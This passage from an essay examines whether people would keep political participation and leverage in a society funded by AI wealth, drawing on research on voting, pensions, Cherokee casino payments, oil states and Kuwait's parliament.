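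Yet almost all the applicants were free that summer, and about a quarter of those the organisers accepted never went to Mississippi. Those who went had closer ties to other volunteers, belonged to more organisations and had more experience of activism. Free time made it easier for students to go, but they also needed friends and organisations to draw them in.

Voting fits the same pattern. Retirees have plenty of free time and vote in large numbers. In the 2020 presidential election, 76% of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Unemployed people also have free time, but Steven Rosenstone found in 1982 that they were less likely to vote than other Americans. Marienthal's villagers also withdrew from politics after losing their jobs.

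In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that the state pension made older Americans more politically active. In the 1950s, they were less active than middle-aged Americans. They became the most active age group as the pension grew, and they wrote to Congress in large numbers when politicians threatened to cut it in the 1980s. The pension gave them a secure income, a shared interest and groups that wanted to organise them. People who lived on payments from an AI-funded state might defend those payments just as fiercely. But they could protect their income while ignoring who made the other decisions.

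Money alone seems to do less. From 1996, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shared casino profits among its members, paying each adult about $4,000 a year. Randall Akee and co-authors (2020) compared families that received the money with neighbours who did not. The parents voted no more than before, but children from the poorer families were more likely to vote once they grew up. David Broockman and co-authors (2024), in the companion study to the American cash trial, found no meaningful effect on political participation.

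Participation didn't fall in either study, which counts against the idea that comfort makes people passive. The results also give little reason to expect a surge of activism. The Cherokee children may have benefited from better schooling or calmer homes, and their families still lived in a society that needed workers. Jobs also give people workmates, unions and practice at running meetings. If a society abolished work, people might have more free time but nobody to organise with, unless it provided these things in some other way.

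### What happens in oil states

Oil states are a harsher test, because some have made their citizens comfortable while reducing the leverage those citizens have. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences.

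Ross found at least some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. The same money pays for police and soldiers. Growth based on oil also tends not to bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise. All three effects could appear in a country that gets its income from AI, which is the fear behind the intelligence curse, though such a country might keep its schools.

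Later researchers disputed the finding. A country with a repressive government and few other industries may end up relying on oil, in which case oil didn't cause the repression. To account for this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some from before they produced any oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after about 1980. Governments had taken over much of the industry from foreign companies during the 1970s, so they collected far more of the money. If that is right, the effect of AI on democracy may depend more on who collects the wealth it produces than on how much it produces.

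Comfortable citizens can resist and still lose, as happened in Kuwait. Before oil, its rulers depended on taxes from merchants. In 1938, leading merchants set up an elected council that tried to control the state's revenue, and the ruler dissolved it within months. Once oil money arrived, he no longer needed their taxes. Jill Crystal (1990) argues that the merchants in effect gave up their political role in return for a share of the wealth. Kuwaitis now pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state.

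Kuwaitis did not become passive, however. Kuwait has had an elected parliament since 1963, and its members have questioned ministers and forced some out. In January 2011, as protests began to spread through the Arab world, the emir announced a grant of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and free basic food for more than a year. That November, protesters stormed the parliament building over alleged corruption, and the prime minister resigned later that month. In 2012, tens of thousands marched against a change to the voting rules.

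Kuwait's emir kept the new voting rules anyway. Earlier emirs had suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986, and in May 2024 a later one dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. People had used parliament to remove a prime minister, but they couldn't stop the ruling family from suspending it.

Some Kuwaitis still had leverage. When oil workers went on strike over pay in April 2016, production fell from nearly 3 million barrels a day to 1.1 million, although the union called off the strike after three days.

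Kuwait's neighbours show that wealth doesn't fully explain how people behave. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also rich and lightly taxed, but they have had much weaker elected bodies and far fewer protests than Kuwaitis. Michael Herb (2014) attributes Kuwait's stronger parliament largely to the threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait at its independence in 1961. The ruling family needed its people's loyalty while it was writing a constitution, and the resulting parliament gave Kuwaitis some influence for decades after the family had stopped needing their taxes.

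### Active but powerless, or early enough

A pessimist can accept that people will vote, march and sign petitions, and still expect them to lose control. On this view, the November ballots already show this happening. People win where they have a veto, such as over a building in their town, and companies work around them. Meanwhile, banks, ministries and armies delegate decisions to AI that never appear on a ballot. By the time people object to those, the authorities no longer need their labour or their taxes, so protests change nothing. This argument is stronger than the original because it works even if the fifth premise is false, and it doesn't require people to be comfortable, ignorant or lazy.

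An optimist can reply that people could use the leverage they have now to obtain rules that would remain after they lose it. In 2026, AI companies still need land, power, permits, engineers and paying customers, and politicians still need votes. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) gave a similar explanation of why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. Workers who could threaten a revolution one year might not be able to the next, so they had little reason to trust a promise of higher benefits later. The vote was worth more to them because elites found it harder to take back.

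By the same reasoning, a $10,000 rebate is a poor price for a town's consent, because residents would spend the money and have no say in the next project. The Wisconsin community made a better bargain by keeping the right to decide. A country could similarly require ministries to train people to write a budget without AI, or give every citizen voting shares in AI companies. Such rules could fail, as Kuwait's constitution did in 2024, but they could also last after nobody needs the work of the people they protect, as pensions have.

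Both sides therefore depend on how fast concern grows compared with how fast people lose leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people make control over AI a priority today and that this share rises by five points a year, reaching half in eight years. If people's leverage falls by 5% of its present level each year, they will still have 60% of it by then, which may be enough to win lasting rules. If it falls by 10% a year, they will have only 20%, so a slow rise in concern could be as harmful as none.

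People may well become concerned late, because they tend to resist changes that have already reached them. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed automation bans in most industries. The exceptions were manufacturing and software engineering, the two most exposed to AI so far. Programmers who went on strike now would have plenty of public sympathy, but their employers already have coding agents that could do much of the work.
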